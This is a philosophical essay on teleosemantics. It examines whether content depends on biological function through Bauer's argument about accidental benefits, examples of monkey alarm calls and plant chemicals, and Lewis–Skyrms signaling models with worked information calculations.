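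Some indeterminacy may be tolerable. When the frog snaps at an experimenter's hand, its signal is wrong whichever candidate content we choose, so a signal can be definitely wrong even if its exact content is indefinite. But teleosemanticists who accept this can't use indeterminacy alone to reject their critics' claim that a plant's chemicals have content, even if nobody can say whether that content is "insects" or "leaf damage."

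### Thoughts that nobody has had before

If content comes from selection, it is unclear how a new thought, or a thought about a new kind of thing, can have any. Flies affected which frogs survived, but microwave ovens had no such effect on our ancestors. Some thoughts may be entirely new, and Papineau doubts that anyone had thought "old tables make good toothpicks" before he wrote it down.

Millikan's answer, as with the belief about Saturn's moons, is that a new item can derive a function from the mechanism that produced it. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains how this works, using her example of a chameleon that changes color to hide:

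1. The mechanism that changes the skin has a *relational* function, which is to make the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on. Selection favored ancestral mechanisms that did this on many backgrounds.
2. When the chameleon sits on a branch with an unusual pattern of green and brown, the mechanism acquires an *adapted* function, which is to produce that pattern. No chameleon need ever have produced it before.
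3. The pattern then has a *derived* function, which is to hide the chameleon from predators. This is what the mechanism does by means of the pattern.

The honeybee's waggle dance is an example of how content can depend on function. The direction and length of part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. The mechanism behind the dance has the function of sending other bees to wherever the dancer found nectar. If she found it somewhere no bee has ever danced about, her dance still has the derived function of sending bees there, and so has content. Papineau thinks human thought works in a similar way, by combining familiar concepts into new thoughts.

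Garson accepts that derived functions can account for new items, but he complains that Millikan first denies that new items have functions and then needs an extra distinction to give them some. Roloff replies that nothing extra is needed, because adapted and derived functions are just relational functions redescribed for particular circumstances, and some functions clearly are relational. This is convincing for the chameleon, since it would be strange to say that selection favored the mechanism for matching backgrounds but that producing this particular pattern on this branch is not part of its function.

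However, if a derived function only redescribes what the mechanism is for, then the new dance or thought has no function beyond the mechanism's. The reply is then enough to defend the claim that content depends on function somewhere in the system, but it gives much less support to the stronger claim that every state with content has its own function of conveying it.

Derived functions are also harder to apply to new concepts than to a chameleon's new colors. Roloff suggests that we may have mechanisms with the function of forming concepts of whatever we have just experienced, so that someone who first hears about democracy forms a concept of democracy. But a chameleon sits on one branch, while someone who hears about democracy at a polling station also experiences a queue, a ballot box and officials, and it is unclear which of these the new concept is about. Millikan holds that we have separate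 mechanisms for learning about different sorts of thing, such as faces and animal species. That narrows the options, but it is less clear what sort of thing democracy is. Derived functions explain how a new concept could have content, but much remains to be explained about which content it has.

False beliefs also pose a problem for derived functions. Roloff says that if our belief-forming mechanisms always worked as they did in past successes, all our beliefs would be true. So Millikan allows an item to have a derived function if it came about in a way that only approximates the normal one, "in some undefined degree." Without this allowance, the theory would have no room for false beliefs, which it was meant to explain. The allowance leaves the boundary vague, but the boundary is also vague for malformed hearts, and nobody concludes from this that hearts have no function.

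Roloff also notes that a new item can derive a function only from a mechanism that already has one, so selection must have occurred at some point.

### Does the standard have to be a function?

The argument from error can be set out in five steps:

1. A state with content can be incorrect.
2. What causes the state can't by itself determine when it is incorrect, because then every cause would count as correct.
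3. So something else must provide a standard of correctness.
4. Functions can provide one.
5. So content depends on function.

The disjunction problem is good evidence for the second step, at least if we count all causes equally, and the third follows from it. The theories of the frog's signal support the fourth, although they differ. But the fifth step doesn't follow unless *only* functions can provide the standard, and the example of Joan and the fox doesn't show that.

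Papineau's own theory illustrates the gap. He says he avoids the disjunction problem by looking at what makes behavior succeed rather than at what causes the signal. He uses function only to define success. Other theories explain content in terms of success without appealing to biological functions. According to success semantics, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a belief is true in the circumstances in which acting on it would satisfy the believer's desires. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed similar theories of signaling, based on whether the receiver achieves its ends.

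Suppose we count a frog's snap as successful if it gets the frog something that helps keep it alive. A signal that makes the frog snap at dirt is then wrong, whatever happened to the frog's ancestors. A teleosemanticist can object that this standard is too loose or that it relies on a hidden notion of function, but either objection needs further argument.

Papineau grants that we could define representation without mentioning selection, just as we could define a watch without mentioning that anyone designed it. He still includes selection because, he argues, every actual system with representations has a history of selection, and researchers need to think about that history to work out what the parts do. He may be right, but this would only show that his definition is more useful, not that a state without a function could never be wrong.

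## Does the difference between functions and accidental benefits allow content without function?

Teleosemanticists usually distinguish an organ's functions, such as the heart's pumping, from its accidental benefits, such as the heart's sounds. The philosopher Mark Bauer argues that this distinction counts against their view. If an effect can be useful without being a function, then a state could in theory convey content usefully without having the function of conveying it. Bauer thinks signaling between plants might be an actual case. Silcox (2018) replied to his paper in *Comments on “Nonfunctional Semantics in Plant Signaling” by Mark Bauer*.

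Bauer argues against the claim that all content is functional, but he finds it plausible that some natural states have semantic functions, meaning functions of conveying content. An abstract on the online archive PhilArchive also credits him with a version of teleosemantics that doesn't rely on history. In his doctoral dissertation, *Normativity without Artifice*, Bauer (2007) headed one section "Semantics as essentially teleological," so he seems to have changed his mind about some cases.

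### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Some effects that help an organism are functions, and others are accidental benefits.
2. When a state has a semantic function, conveying content is one of its helpful effects, and that effect is also a function.
3. Any kind of helpful effect that can be a function can also occur as an accidental benefit.
4. So a state can convey content as an accidental benefit, which makes it a nonfunctional semantic state.

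Steps 1 and 4 are Bauer's own. Steps 2 and 3 are a reconstruction of how he gets from one to the other.

Bauer's argument works with any theory of function that allows for accidental benefits, as most do. Neander counts a benefit as accidental if selection hasn't favored the trait for it, while someone who thinks a function is a regular contribution to survival would count a benefit as accidental if it is a fluke.

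Pumping supports step 3. Suppose a mutation gives a small animal a stretch of blood vessel that squeezes rhythmically and pushes its blood along, although none of its ancestors had anything similar. The pumping benefits the animal, but on a selected-effect theory it isn't yet the vessel's function, just as deterring flies wasn't the function of the first zebra's stripes. Every effect that selection has favored was once beneficial without yet being a function. So selected-effect theorists have to accept step 3, at least for the things that traits do.

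This is a problem for anyone who claims that an alarm call literally has the function of conveying the content that an eagle is near. On Neander's definition, the call has that function only if earlier calls conveyed the same content and selection favored the callers for it. But the earliest of those calls conveyed the content before selection had favored callers for doing so, so they had content without the function of conveying it. Derived functions don't help unless we can describe the underlying mechanism's function without mentioning content.

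Teleosemanticists can describe the call's function that way too, by saying that selection favored the calls because they sent other monkeys under cover when an eagle was near. The earliest calls did this but had no content, and later calls have content because selection favored the earlier ones. The theories of the frog's signal already start from a function, whether indicating something, responding to it or guiding a snap toward it, and use that function to explain content. So the literal claim that all content is functional is hard to defend, but few of the main theories seem to depend on it.

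### Is representing more like pumping or like being defective?

Before pumping becomes its function, the mutant vessel can pump but can't malfunction. If it stops squeezing after a week, the animal loses a benefit and may die, yet the vessel isn't defective, because pumping was never its function. A descendant's vessel that stops squeezing after selection has favored pumping vessels for thousands of generations is defective. The two vessels may be physically identical and may have stopped for the same reason.

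Pumping is an activity, while being defective is a status that depends on a standard as well as on what the vessel does. Similarly, the wind can roll a soccer ball between the posts on an empty field just as a player can, but that isn't a goal because there is no game.

Weber's *How objective are biological functions?* relies on an analysis in which a statement about function relates four things: an item, an activity such as pumping, a type of system, and a goal state such as survival. Weber argues that without a goal state, the statement is neither true nor false. The activity is only one of the four, so it can occur without a function. It doesn't follow that a status that depends on function can also exist without one.

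Bauer's argument therefore succeeds if representing is an activity, but fails if representing is a status like being defective, because step 3 would not apply to it.

Imagine a species of monkey that has no alarm calls. A mutation makes one female bark whenever she sees an eagle. The other monkeys run for cover at any sudden loud noise, so her bark saves some of them. After selection has favored the habit, her great-granddaughter's bark will help later monkeys in exactly the same way. If the great-granddaughter's bark warns the others about eagles, it seems odd to deny that the first one did. We also describe signals with verbs of action, such as "warn" and "inform." Both points favor treating representation as an activity.

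On the other hand, suppose the great-granddaughter barks once at an eagle and once at a parrot. The two barks can sound the same and send the same monkeys into the same bushes, although one is correct and the other is false. So being false isn't something a bark does, and neither is having a correctness condition, which both barks have. In this respect, content looks more like a status.

Millikan treats "representation" as a function term. In the abstract of *Neuroscience and teleosemantics* (2020) on PhilArchive, she says that we call things representations if they have a certain kind of function and perform it in a certain kind of way.

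But even if content is a status, it may not depend on function. Being an only child, for example, is a status that doesn't depend on anyone's function. Teleosemanticists can point out that falsehood resembles malfunction, since both involve falling short of a standard. The resemblance is imperfect, though, because a healthy monkey can give a false alarm. So the status reading blocks Bauer's argument only if content's status depends on function, and neither Bauer nor his opponents can simply assume the answer that suits them.

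The word "possible" in Bauer's conclusion raises a similar difficulty. Schulte (2020), in another abstract on PhilArchive, describes standard teleosemantics as a scientific hypothesis that intentional states (roughly, states with content) are states with a history of selection, much as water is H₂O. If the hypothesis is true, content without selection is impossible even if we can describe it without contradiction, just as water without hydrogen is. Schulte thinks the usual version of this analogy has a fundamental problem. Bauer also doesn't rely on what we can imagine, since his argument starts from a distinction that teleosemanticists accept. The comparison with water therefore doesn't answer him by itself, but it shows that a coherent description of content without selection isn't enough to establish that such content is possible.

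### Could the first bark be wrong?

The obvious reply to Bauer is that an accidental benefit has no standard of correctness. When the first monkey barks at a parrot, her bark doesn't help, just as the mutant vessel doesn't help once it stops squeezing, but there seems to be no reason to add that the bark is false.

The general idea behind this reply is published. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines teleosemantic theories by their dependence on function, and Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, likewise writes that on these theories psychological norms inherit their force from biological function. The use of this idea against the first bark is a reconstruction.

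Bauer's dissertation supports the reply. He argues that a thing's function is what it ought to do, which may differ from what it does or even could do. For example, the aviation pioneer Samuel Langley built an apparatus to launch his flying machine. According to Bauer, the apparatus had the function of providing lift, although the laws of physics meant it never could have. He adds that success and failure presuppose some standard. If so, we can ask what standard the first bark fails to meet.

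A nonfunctionalist, someone who accepts nonfunctional semantic states, could answer that correctness requires less than this. Langley's apparatus ought to have launched the machine, but to call a bark false is only to say that the world isn't as the bark indicates, which doesn't imply that the bark ought to have been different. The nonfunctionalist still needs a condition under which the bark is true, and an obvious candidate is that an eagle is near, because running for cover helps the monkeys then and wastes their time otherwise. This answer seems reasonable, but it depends on an account of what counts as helping that doesn't rely on function.

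The nonfunctionalist could also question whether selection provides a standard at all. Bauer presses this doubt in the dissertation, though he later defends the existence of norms in nature. The Moon's gravity helps explain the tides and its magnetic field doesn't, but nobody concludes that the Moon's gravity is *for* making tides. So separating the effects that matter to an explanation from those that don't isn't enough to create a standard. Selection adds the fact that some lineages died out and others survived. Bauer quotes William James's complaint that Darwinians talk as if survival were a goal that exists in the physical world, when it is a goal only for a mind that cares about it.

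If James is right, an inherited alarm call has no more basis for content than the first bark. But this does little to support Bauer's conclusion, because he holds that the first bark has content, and James's view threatens to leave both calls without a standard of correctness.

Rama offers a different kind of support, pointing out that only individuals, not populations, make errors. If one frog misjudges what it sees and another of the same species doesn't, something must differ between the two frogs, and it can't be the history of their species, which they share. He thinks that teleosemanticists leave a gap in their explanation when they use population history to explain what makes an individual a representing system. They also risk what other writers call the phylogeny fallacy, which is answering a question about how an individual works by explaining how its population evolved.

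A nonfunctionalist could conclude that what makes the first bark a representation must also be a fact about the monkeys as they are now. But I expect a teleosemanticist would separate two questions.

Facts about a particular frog explain why it erred, but history may still explain why its signal counts as an error at all, as with the two vessels that stopped for the same physical reason. Rama also appeals to history, but he proposes to replace population-level selection with explanations of how developmental mechanisms change along a lineage.

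### What if the function belongs to the hearers?

Another reply is that the first bark does have a correctness condition, which comes from a function in the hearers. They run from loud noises, and this habit presumably has the function of getting them away from danger. Papineau's recipe starts from the receiver's function, so it would give the bark a content something like "danger here." In *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, Withrington attributes a similar view to the most influential teleosemantic approach to animal signals, though he proposes a hybrid account of his own. The view about receivers is published, but applying it to an accidental signal is a reconstruction.

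Bauer can welcome this reply. Like the leaking plant's chemicals, the bark would have content that refutes the claim that all content is functional, but not the weaker claim that content depends on function somewhere in the system. Millikan would deny that the bark has any content, because it fails her requirement of cooperation, so for her it would not refute even the first claim.

To threaten the weaker claim, a nonfunctionalist has to remove the hearers' function too. Suppose the monkeys don't normally run from noises, but this particular bark happens to trigger a nerve defect that makes their legs carry them into the bushes. They are just as safe as before, but it is much less tempting to say that the bark meant anything to them, because it seems to move them more as a shove would.

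That reaction gives the weaker claim only a little support. Removing the function also removes any intelligent use of the bark, and the lack of such use could explain our reluctance just as well. A fairer test would keep the monkeys' abilities the same and change only their history.

### What if the bark is only useful information?

A teleosemanticist can also accept every fact about the first bark and say that it shows only that natural information can help by accident. For example, a heart murmur can lead a doctor to a leaking valve, but many healthy children have harmless murmurs. When a harmless murmur misleads a doctor, only the diagnosis is false. So an effect can be accidental, helpful and informative without having content of its own.

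This reply, as applied to Bauer, is a reconstruction, but it draws on a published worry. Souza Filho (2022), in an abstract on PhilArchive, notes that critics call naturalist theories of representation too liberal for counting states as representations when they aren't. If the first bark has content merely because it carries useful information, murmurs should have content too.

The nonfunctionalist's best answer is that the bark differs from the murmur in how its receivers use it. A doctor interprets the murmur, and any error belongs to the doctor's belief, whereas the monkeys simply respond to the bark. The teleosemanticist might reply that the error still belongs to the receiver, because something in the monkeys' brains wrongly registers danger. But the same is true when monkeys hear an inherited alarm call when there is no danger, and most teleosemanticists think that call can itself be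 false. So the error in the hearer can't be what distinguishes the bark from the inherited call.

Patrick Butlin's *Representation and the active consumer* (2020) argues, according to PhilArchive, that even a simple transducer, a device that turns one kind of input into another kind of output, can produce representations if something consumes them in the right way. A nonfunctionalist could then say that the murmur lacks content because no system of the right kind consumes it. But it is hard to specify the right way of consuming a signal without mentioning what the consumer is for.

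Information and content may also not be the only options. Green's *Organic meaning* proposes a kind of meaning between Grice's natural meaning and the kind that depends on a speaker's intentions. Organic meaning includes cases of communication, but it doesn't require an intention to affect anyone's thoughts. The first bark might have organic meaning. That would help Bauer only if something can count as communication without having the function of communicating, which is close to our original question.

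### Does the first bark have a causal-role function?

On Cummins's theory, the first bark already has a function because it contributes to the group's capacity to avoid eagles. Someone could therefore reply that Bauer's example isn't free of functions, though this reply is again a reconstruction from a published theory.

But this reply gives up the distinction that Bauer's argument begins with. If every contribution to a capacity we want to explain is a function, then there are no accidental benefits relative to that capacity, so step 1 is false and the argument fails. The reply has a serious drawback for a teleosemanticist, though, because causal-role functions don't explain malfunction well, and explaining failure was one of the main attractions of using functions in a theory of content.

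A more careful version would use a theory of function between these extremes, one that ignores history but still allows for accidents and failures. Bauer and Nanay have both looked for one. Hundertmark argues that all such theories face a dilemma because they rely on the dispositions of whatever produces or consumes the representation. Even if one of them works, Bauer can repeat his argument by asking whether conveying content could be among the benefits that the theory counts as accidental.

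So changing the theory of function may reclassify the first bark, but the general problem remains. A teleosemanticist who keeps the distinction in step 1 has to explain why content, unlike pumping, can't be an accidental benefit. The best available explanation is still that content is a status that depends on function.

### How much of this is about the word "semantic"?

Both sides can agree that the first monkey barks mostly at eagles, that the others run, that running saves some of them, and that selection hasn't yet favored any of this. They disagree about whether to call the bark semantic, which seems to be a dispute about a word.

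Philosophers also disagree about what a state needs in order to have content. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin claim that teleosemantics accounts only for a poorer relation between a creature and the world, not for content. According to PhilArchive's summary of *Teleosemantics and the Hard Problem of Content* (2022), Stephen Mann and Ross Pain reply that this objection relies on two criteria. One is that a state with content must be able to be true or false. The other, called intensionality, is roughly that content depends on how a state presents something, so "fly" and "frog food" can differ in content even when they pick out the same insect. Someone who insists on intensionality may deny that either the first bark or the great-granddaughter's has content, in which case we learn nothing about function by comparing them.

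Teleosemanticists also differ in how much they claim. In *A Mark of the Mental*, a review of Neander's book of the same title, Martinez says that teleosemanticists seek sufficient conditions for a mental state to be a representation. If that is all they seek, they can accept Bauer's conclusion, because there may be other ways to be a representation. His conclusion conflicts only with views like Millikan's, which make function necessary.

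The dispute becomes more than verbal once we ask what content is supposed to explain. The monkeys are running now because there was a bark and they run from barks. That explanation is the same for the first bark and for the great-granddaughter's, whatever the history of selection. Ori Hacohen makes a related complaint about neuroscience in *The problem with appealing to history in defining neural representations* (2022). He argues that defining representations by their history has anti-representationalist consequences, although representations seem to play a large part in neuroscientists' explanations.

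To explain why monkeys still bark at eagles many generations later, we need to mention selection. Shea's abstract on PhilArchive says that correctness conditions are conditions that help explain how selection came to stabilize an outcome. For the great-granddaughter's bark, the condition is that an eagle was near. At the time of the first bark, selection had not yet stabilized any outcome, so there was nothing of this kind to explain. A nonfunctionalist can reply that the presence of an eagle also explains why the first bark did any good. That is true, but we can easily explain a single success without content, by saying that the bark made the monkeys run and that an eagle happened to be there.

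Attributing content to the bark would explain more if the monkeys responded to it flexibly. Suppose that on hearing it they also look up, keep away from open branches and call their young down from the treetops, depending on where they are. Saying that the bark told them there was an eagle would explain this whole pattern, while saying that it made them run would not. If an accidental signal could produce behavior like this, the case for calling it semantic would be much stronger. But monkeys that respond so well to a new bark have probably learned to, and if Garson is right, learning gives things functions too.

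## Can a signalling system carry content if signalling is not its function?

The first monkey's bark is hard to judge partly because we haven't said how much information it gives the other monkeys, or how much they gain by running. Mathematical models of signaling can quantify both. These quantities don't depend on how the sender and the receiver came to behave as they do, so the models help to isolate what selection adds.

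### Lewis's signaling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard model in 1969. The world is in one of several states, and only the sender can observe which. The sender sends a signal, and the receiver responds to the signal by choosing an act. The simplest version has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, and each state has one right act. Both players get a payoff if the receiver performs the right act, and otherwise neither does.

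The signals mean nothing at the start. The sender could use signal 1 for state 1 and signal 2 for state 2, or the reverse, and either way works perfectly if the receiver's rule matches. Lewis called each of these matched pairs of rules a signalling system. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own rule.

Lewis assumed that the players were rational. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, replaced their reasoning with evolution or simple learning. In one version the players learn by drawing colored balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, with a color for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with a color for each act. Whenever the act is right, each player adds a ball of the color they drew to the urn they drew it from. Skyrms reports a proof that players who learn this way reach a signaling system with probability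 one, so signaling can develop without intelligence on either side.

### Measuring what a signal tells the receiver

For Skyrms, a signal carries information about a state if the state's probability given the signal differs from its overall probability. He describes the signal as "changing" the probability, but *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* points out that he means only this difference, not that an eagle alarm, for example, causes eagles to appear.

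Skyrms represents the informational content of a signal as a list with one entry for each state:

log₂ [P(state given the signal) / P(state)]

An entry is positive if the state is more likely given the signal, and negative if it is less likely. If a signal leaves only one of four equally likely states possible, that state's entry is 2 and the other entries are minus infinity. The quantity of information in the signal is the average of the entries, weighted by how likely each state is given the signal. In this example, it is 2 bits.

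Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, use a simpler list, which gives only the probability of each state once the signal has occurred. They add that a signal has no informational content if it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. On either version, informational content depends only on how common the states are and on the sender's rule, not on what the receiver does.

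In the urn game, signals carry more information as the players learn. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), which still uses Skyrms's measure, describes signals as arbitrary and uninformative before any learning. Once the players have a signaling system, each signal carries one bit, exactly enough to identify the state. If every urn starts with one ball of each color, and the players first succeed by using signal 1 in state 1, the sender will then use signal 1 two-thirds of the time in state 1 and half the time in state 2. The signal now raises the probability of state 1 from 0.5 to 0.57 and carries about 0.015 bits.

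The urn game is a poor candidate for content without function. By the time a signal carries any information, learning has begun to favor it, and that may be enough to give it a function. A better candidate would be a sender whose behavior correlates with the world for reasons unrelated to signalling.

### A plant that warns its neighbor by accident

Imagine two plants growing side by side. Herbivores are present with probability 0.2, and when they are present they attack the first plant. It releases a volatile chemical, meaning one that evaporates easily into the air, with probability 0.9 if it is under attack and 0.1 if it isn't. The chemical's informational content follows from these figures:

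- The probability of the chemical is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.
- The probability of herbivores given the chemical is 0.18 / 0.26 = 9/13, or about 0.69.
- The entries in Skyrms's list are 1.791 for herbivores and −1.379 for no herbivores.
- The quantity of information is (9/13) × 1.791 − (4/13) × 1.379, or about 0.82 bits.

The absence of the chemical lowers the probability of herbivores to about 0.03, but it carries only 0.2 bits of information because herbivores were already unlikely.

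The neighbor can defend itself at a cost of 3, which averts a loss of 10 if herbivores are present. Compared with never defending, its expected gain is:

- never defending: 0
- always defending: 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1
- defending only when it detects the chemical: 0.18 × 10 − 0.26 × 3 = 1.02

A neighbor that always knew whether herbivores were present would gain 0.2 × (10 − 3) = 1.4. The chemical gives an actual neighbor nearly three-quarters of that gain.

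Now suppose this is the first generation in which any of this happens. Damaged leaves simply leak the chemical, and a mutation makes the neighbor defend itself when the chemical reaches it. By the hundredth generation, selection has spread the neighbor's response through the population. If herbivores are still as common and defenses still take as many resources, every number above is the same as in the first generation. Selection has changed how many plants respond, but not the information the chemical carries for a plant that responds or how much that plant gains.

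These numbers don't yet show that the chemical has content, though. About 31 percent of the time when the neighbor detects it, there are no herbivores. Neither list of probabilities implies that the chemical is false in those cases, because neither rules out the absence of herbivores. Skyrms would call this misinformation, since the chemical has raised the probability of a state that isn't actual. But as Shea and colleagues point out, misinformation in this sense is quite different from false content.

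Informational content also does not depend on payoffs. If the mutation had made the neighbor defend itself only when the chemical was *absent*, its expected gain would be −2.02, but the chemical would still carry 0.82 bits. Skyrms discusses a similar case, in which the receiver always chooses the wrong act. The signals carry the maximum possible information, but he finds it natural to say that they have not successfully transmitted it.

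### Functional content

Shea and colleagues therefore define a second kind of content, which they call functional content. A signal has it only if three conditions hold:

1. The sender and the receiver are at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains. Learning can count as such a process.
2. The receiver responds to this signal differently from at least one other signal.
3. There is a state of the world that sometimes obtains when the sender sends the signal, and the fit between that state and the receiver's response helps to keep both sides behaving as they do.

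That state is the signal's functional content. If several states play this role, the content is a list of those states, each weighted by its contribution.

Functional content can be false. Shea and colleagues illustrate this with a mating game in which females want to mate only with high-quality males, while all males want to mate. Males can send a signal that harms low-quality males more than high-quality ones. In one equilibrium, high-quality males always send it, low-quality males sometimes do, and females accept half of the males that send it. Only half of the senders are high-quality, so the signal's informational content rules nothing out. But signalling makes both sexes better off only when the male is high-quality. The signal's functional content is therefore "high-quality male," which is false whenever a low-quality male sends it. Biologists likewise say that some of the males in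 such games lie.

So functional content depends on stabilization and informational content does not. It is less clear how much history stabilization requires. Our plants are already at an equilibrium in the first generation, because the neighbor couldn't do better by changing its rule and, we can suppose, the leak neither helps nor harms the plant that leaks. But selection hasn't yet maintained anything, so on the natural reading of the first condition, the chemical has no functional content. We could also read the condition more loosely, to mean that selection *would* remove plants that behaved differently. The chemical would then satisfy it from the start, and functional content would no longer depend on the past.

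Applying the definition to the plants raises two other problems. The first is that the sender must benefit too. If the leaking plant gains nothing when its neighbor defends itself, the chemical has no functional content that the two plants share, even in the hundredth generation. Shea and colleagues allow separate lists for the sender and the receiver when their interests differ, so one could still say that the chemical has content for the neighbor alone.

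The other problem, a technical one, is that the definition counts only states in which a player does better than a baseline, its average payoff without signaling. I measured the neighbor's gains against never defending, so its baseline is 0, and it gains 7 by defending when herbivores are present. If we record its losses instead, a plant that never defends loses 2 on average, while one that defends when attacked loses 3 even if the defense works. On the published formula, the chemical then has no functional content for the neighbor, although we have changed only how we record the payoffs. This happens because being under attack is worse than average even for a plant that does the best it can, and the same is true of a monkey running from an eagle. Shea and colleagues notice a related difficulty with costly signals and suggest a more local baseline, which might also solve this problem.

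### What selection adds

Selection doesn't give the chemical its information or make the neighbor's response useful. It also doesn't seem necessary for a plausible correctness condition. In the first generation, defending already gains 7 if herbivores are present and loses 3 if they aren't. If we count the chemical as correct when the response it causes benefits the neighbor, it is correct when herbivores are present and incorrect otherwise.

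Selection clearly adds an explanation of the response, as it does for the monkeys' inherited alarm call. By the hundredth generation, the neighbor responds partly because herbivores were usually present when its ancestors responded. If content is supposed to explain such responses, this is a good reason not to attribute content to the signal in the first generation.

Selection may also settle whose payoffs count. If the neighbor is a weed, a farmer would rather the herbivores ate it, so by the farmer's payoffs, defending succeeds when it wastes the weed's energy. Selection gives a reason to use the plant's fitness instead, because fitness affected which plants survived. A nonfunctionalist can answer that the plant's survival matters to its own behavior in a way that the farmer's profit doesn't, but must then explain why without appealing to what the plant's parts are for.

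Others have tried to derive correctness conditions from signaling models without assigning functions to the signals. Jonathan Birch proposed in 2014 that a signal's content is the information it *would* carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal (summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information*, 2024). For our plants, that equilibrium is presumably one in which the first plant releases the chemical when, and only when, herbivores are present. The chemical would then mean "herbivores" in every generation, and could be false in every one. However, a plant that released the chemical half the time, whether or not herbivores were present, would be equally close to two equilibria in which the chemical has opposite meanings.

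Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett proposed in 2019 that a signal gets its content from the situations in which the sender and receiver have a common interest. That works well for the mating game but not for our plants if the leaking plant neither gains nor loses from what its neighbor does. Artiga, Birch and Martínez report in *The Meaning of Biological Signals* that Godfrey-Smith criticizes both proposals and argues that functional content accounts for falsehood better.

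All these approaches also depend on how we divide the world into states, which Artiga and colleagues call the partition problem. I described the plants' world as either containing herbivores or not. If I had distinguished caterpillars from aphids, and the defense worked only on caterpillars, the signal's content based on payoffs would have been "caterpillars" instead. We can use the model to find which of the listed states matters, but not to decide which states to list. This problem is much like that of whether the frog's signal means "fly" or "food," so selection doesn't obviously solve it either.

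### Signals, cues and accidents

Biologists usually classify interactions like this one by their evolutionary history. On the most widely accepted definition, from John Maynard Smith and David Harper's 2003 book *Animal Signals*, a signal is an act or structure that changes the behavior of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has also evolved. A cue didn't evolve because of its effect on the receiver. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a wolf that can tell from an injured deer's limp that the deer will be easy prey. The limp didn't evolve to inform wolves, even if wolves evolved to look for it. In coercion, by contrast, the receiver's response hasn't evolved, as Artiga explains in *Signals Are Minimal Causes*.

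These distinctions give four possibilities for our plants:

| | The neighbor's response evolved to use the chemical | The neighbor's response did not evolve to use it |
|---|---|---|
| The first plant's release of the chemical evolved because of its effect on neighbors | Signal: the plant warns, and the neighbor heeds the warning | Coercion: the plant releases a chemical that stunts its neighbor |
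| The release did not evolve because of that effect | Cue: the plant leaks, and the neighbor has evolved to notice | Accidental interaction: the plant leaks, and the neighbor happens to arm itself |

At first, the plants interact only by accident. Once selection has favored the neighbor's response, the chemical is a cue. It becomes a signal if selection later favors releasing it because of its effect on neighbors. The amount of information can stay at 0.82 bits throughout these changes.

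Millikan holds that only signals have content, and only if the sender and receiver cooperate. Artiga defends this view, though he requires only that their interests partly overlap. Receiver-based theories, such as those of Ulrich Stegmann and Rosa Cao, do not require an evolved sender, so they attribute content to cues too. On Stegmann's theory, even smoke or tree rings can represent something if an organism has evolved to use them. None of these theories attributes content to coercion or accidental interactions, because the receiver has no function that depends on what the chemical corresponds to.

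For the purposes of Bauer's argument, a cue is therefore like a bark whose content comes from its hearers' function. Only an accidental interaction that carried content would threaten the claim that content depends on function somewhere in the system.

Receiver-based theories also have odd consequences. Male wolf spiders wave and tap their forelegs to court females, and jumping spiders use the display to find wolf spiders to eat. According to Artiga, Stegmann's theory implies that a display that only a jumping spider sees means that food is around, and that one nobody sees means nothing. It seems more natural to say that the male is advertising for a mate in both cases. But it is less clear that a chemical that leaks from a leaf and drifts over bare ground means anything, perhaps because we don't think of the leaf as addressing anyone.

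A single structure can be both a signal and a cue. Stegmann (2013) says that a rattlesnake's rattle has probably evolved to ward off predators by conveying that the snake is venomous, which makes it a signal. But rattling can also be a cue, because an animal might learn something from the rate of the clicks that the rattle didn't evolve to convey. So we have to ask whether the rattle's content is functional separately for each thing an animal might learn from it.

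Some fireflies show another way in which the table is too simple. Female *Photuris versicolor* attract males of other species by copying the flashes of those species' females, and then eat the males. The copied flash evolved because it attracts males, while the males' response evolved for finding mates. The flash therefore seems to fit Maynard Smith and Harper's definition of a signal, although the two sides don't cooperate.

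Artiga offers a defender of Millikan two replies. The first is that the predator's flash belongs to the same kind as the flash it copies, and so has the same content. The second is that it has no content and the male mistakes it for a signal. He compares the flash to a cluster of blister beetle larvae that looks and smells like a female bee. Male bees try to mate with the cluster, but that doesn't make it a bee.

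The first answer doesn't help with our first-generation plant, which isn't copying anything. The second applies quite well, since we could say, as with the first bark, that the error lies in a state inside the receiver. But on Millikan's view that state needs a function to have content, and a new mutation hasn't given it one. The second answer is much stronger if the neighbor's response has evolved, as with a cue.

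### Can we define a signal without purpose?

In *Signals without teleology*, Bergstrom, Huttegger and Zollman (2020) do not accept that signals must have evolved to be signals. They define a signal without referring to its form or purpose, using a distinction between moves in a game that reveal information and moves that conceal it. Roughly, a move reveals information if another player can learn something from it that they wouldn't otherwise know. For example, turning a playing card face up reveals information, and slipping it back into the deck conceals it.

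On this approach, something is a signal because of its place in the interaction, whatever its history. If releasing the chemical counts as a move, the release carries information about herbivores in the first generation as well as the hundredth. A chemical that a plant releases constantly to stunt its neighbors carries no information about herbivores, even if it evolved for its effect on those neighbors. So the definition doesn't count every interaction as a signal. Limps and footprints may be harder to exclude, because they also carry information.

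Biologists usually include evolution in their definitions of a signal, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives two reasons. The evolutionary clauses exclude things that achieve an effect by accident, since signals and responses should reflect typical behavior in a population. They also let biologists say that a signal has a purpose without crediting the animal with thoughts for which there is no evidence. The encyclopedia adds that learning could play the same role as selection on genes.

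The first reason is a good one for excluding a single lucky bark. It is weaker against our plants, because leaking could be typical. Every damaged leaf of that species might leak for chemical reasons, and only the neighbor's response is new. The second reason doesn't count against Bergstrom and colleagues, whose definition doesn't mention purpose.

Another practical reason to care about evolution is that it helps explain why signalling lasts. Artiga quotes the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, who argue that receivers should evolve to ignore a signal that on average carries no information that benefits them, and that senders then gain nothing by sending it. This explains why lasting systems tend to involve some common interest. But the argument is about which systems persist, and a system can have content without persisting. For example, the words of a language with one surviving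 speaker still have meaning, even though the language may not last.

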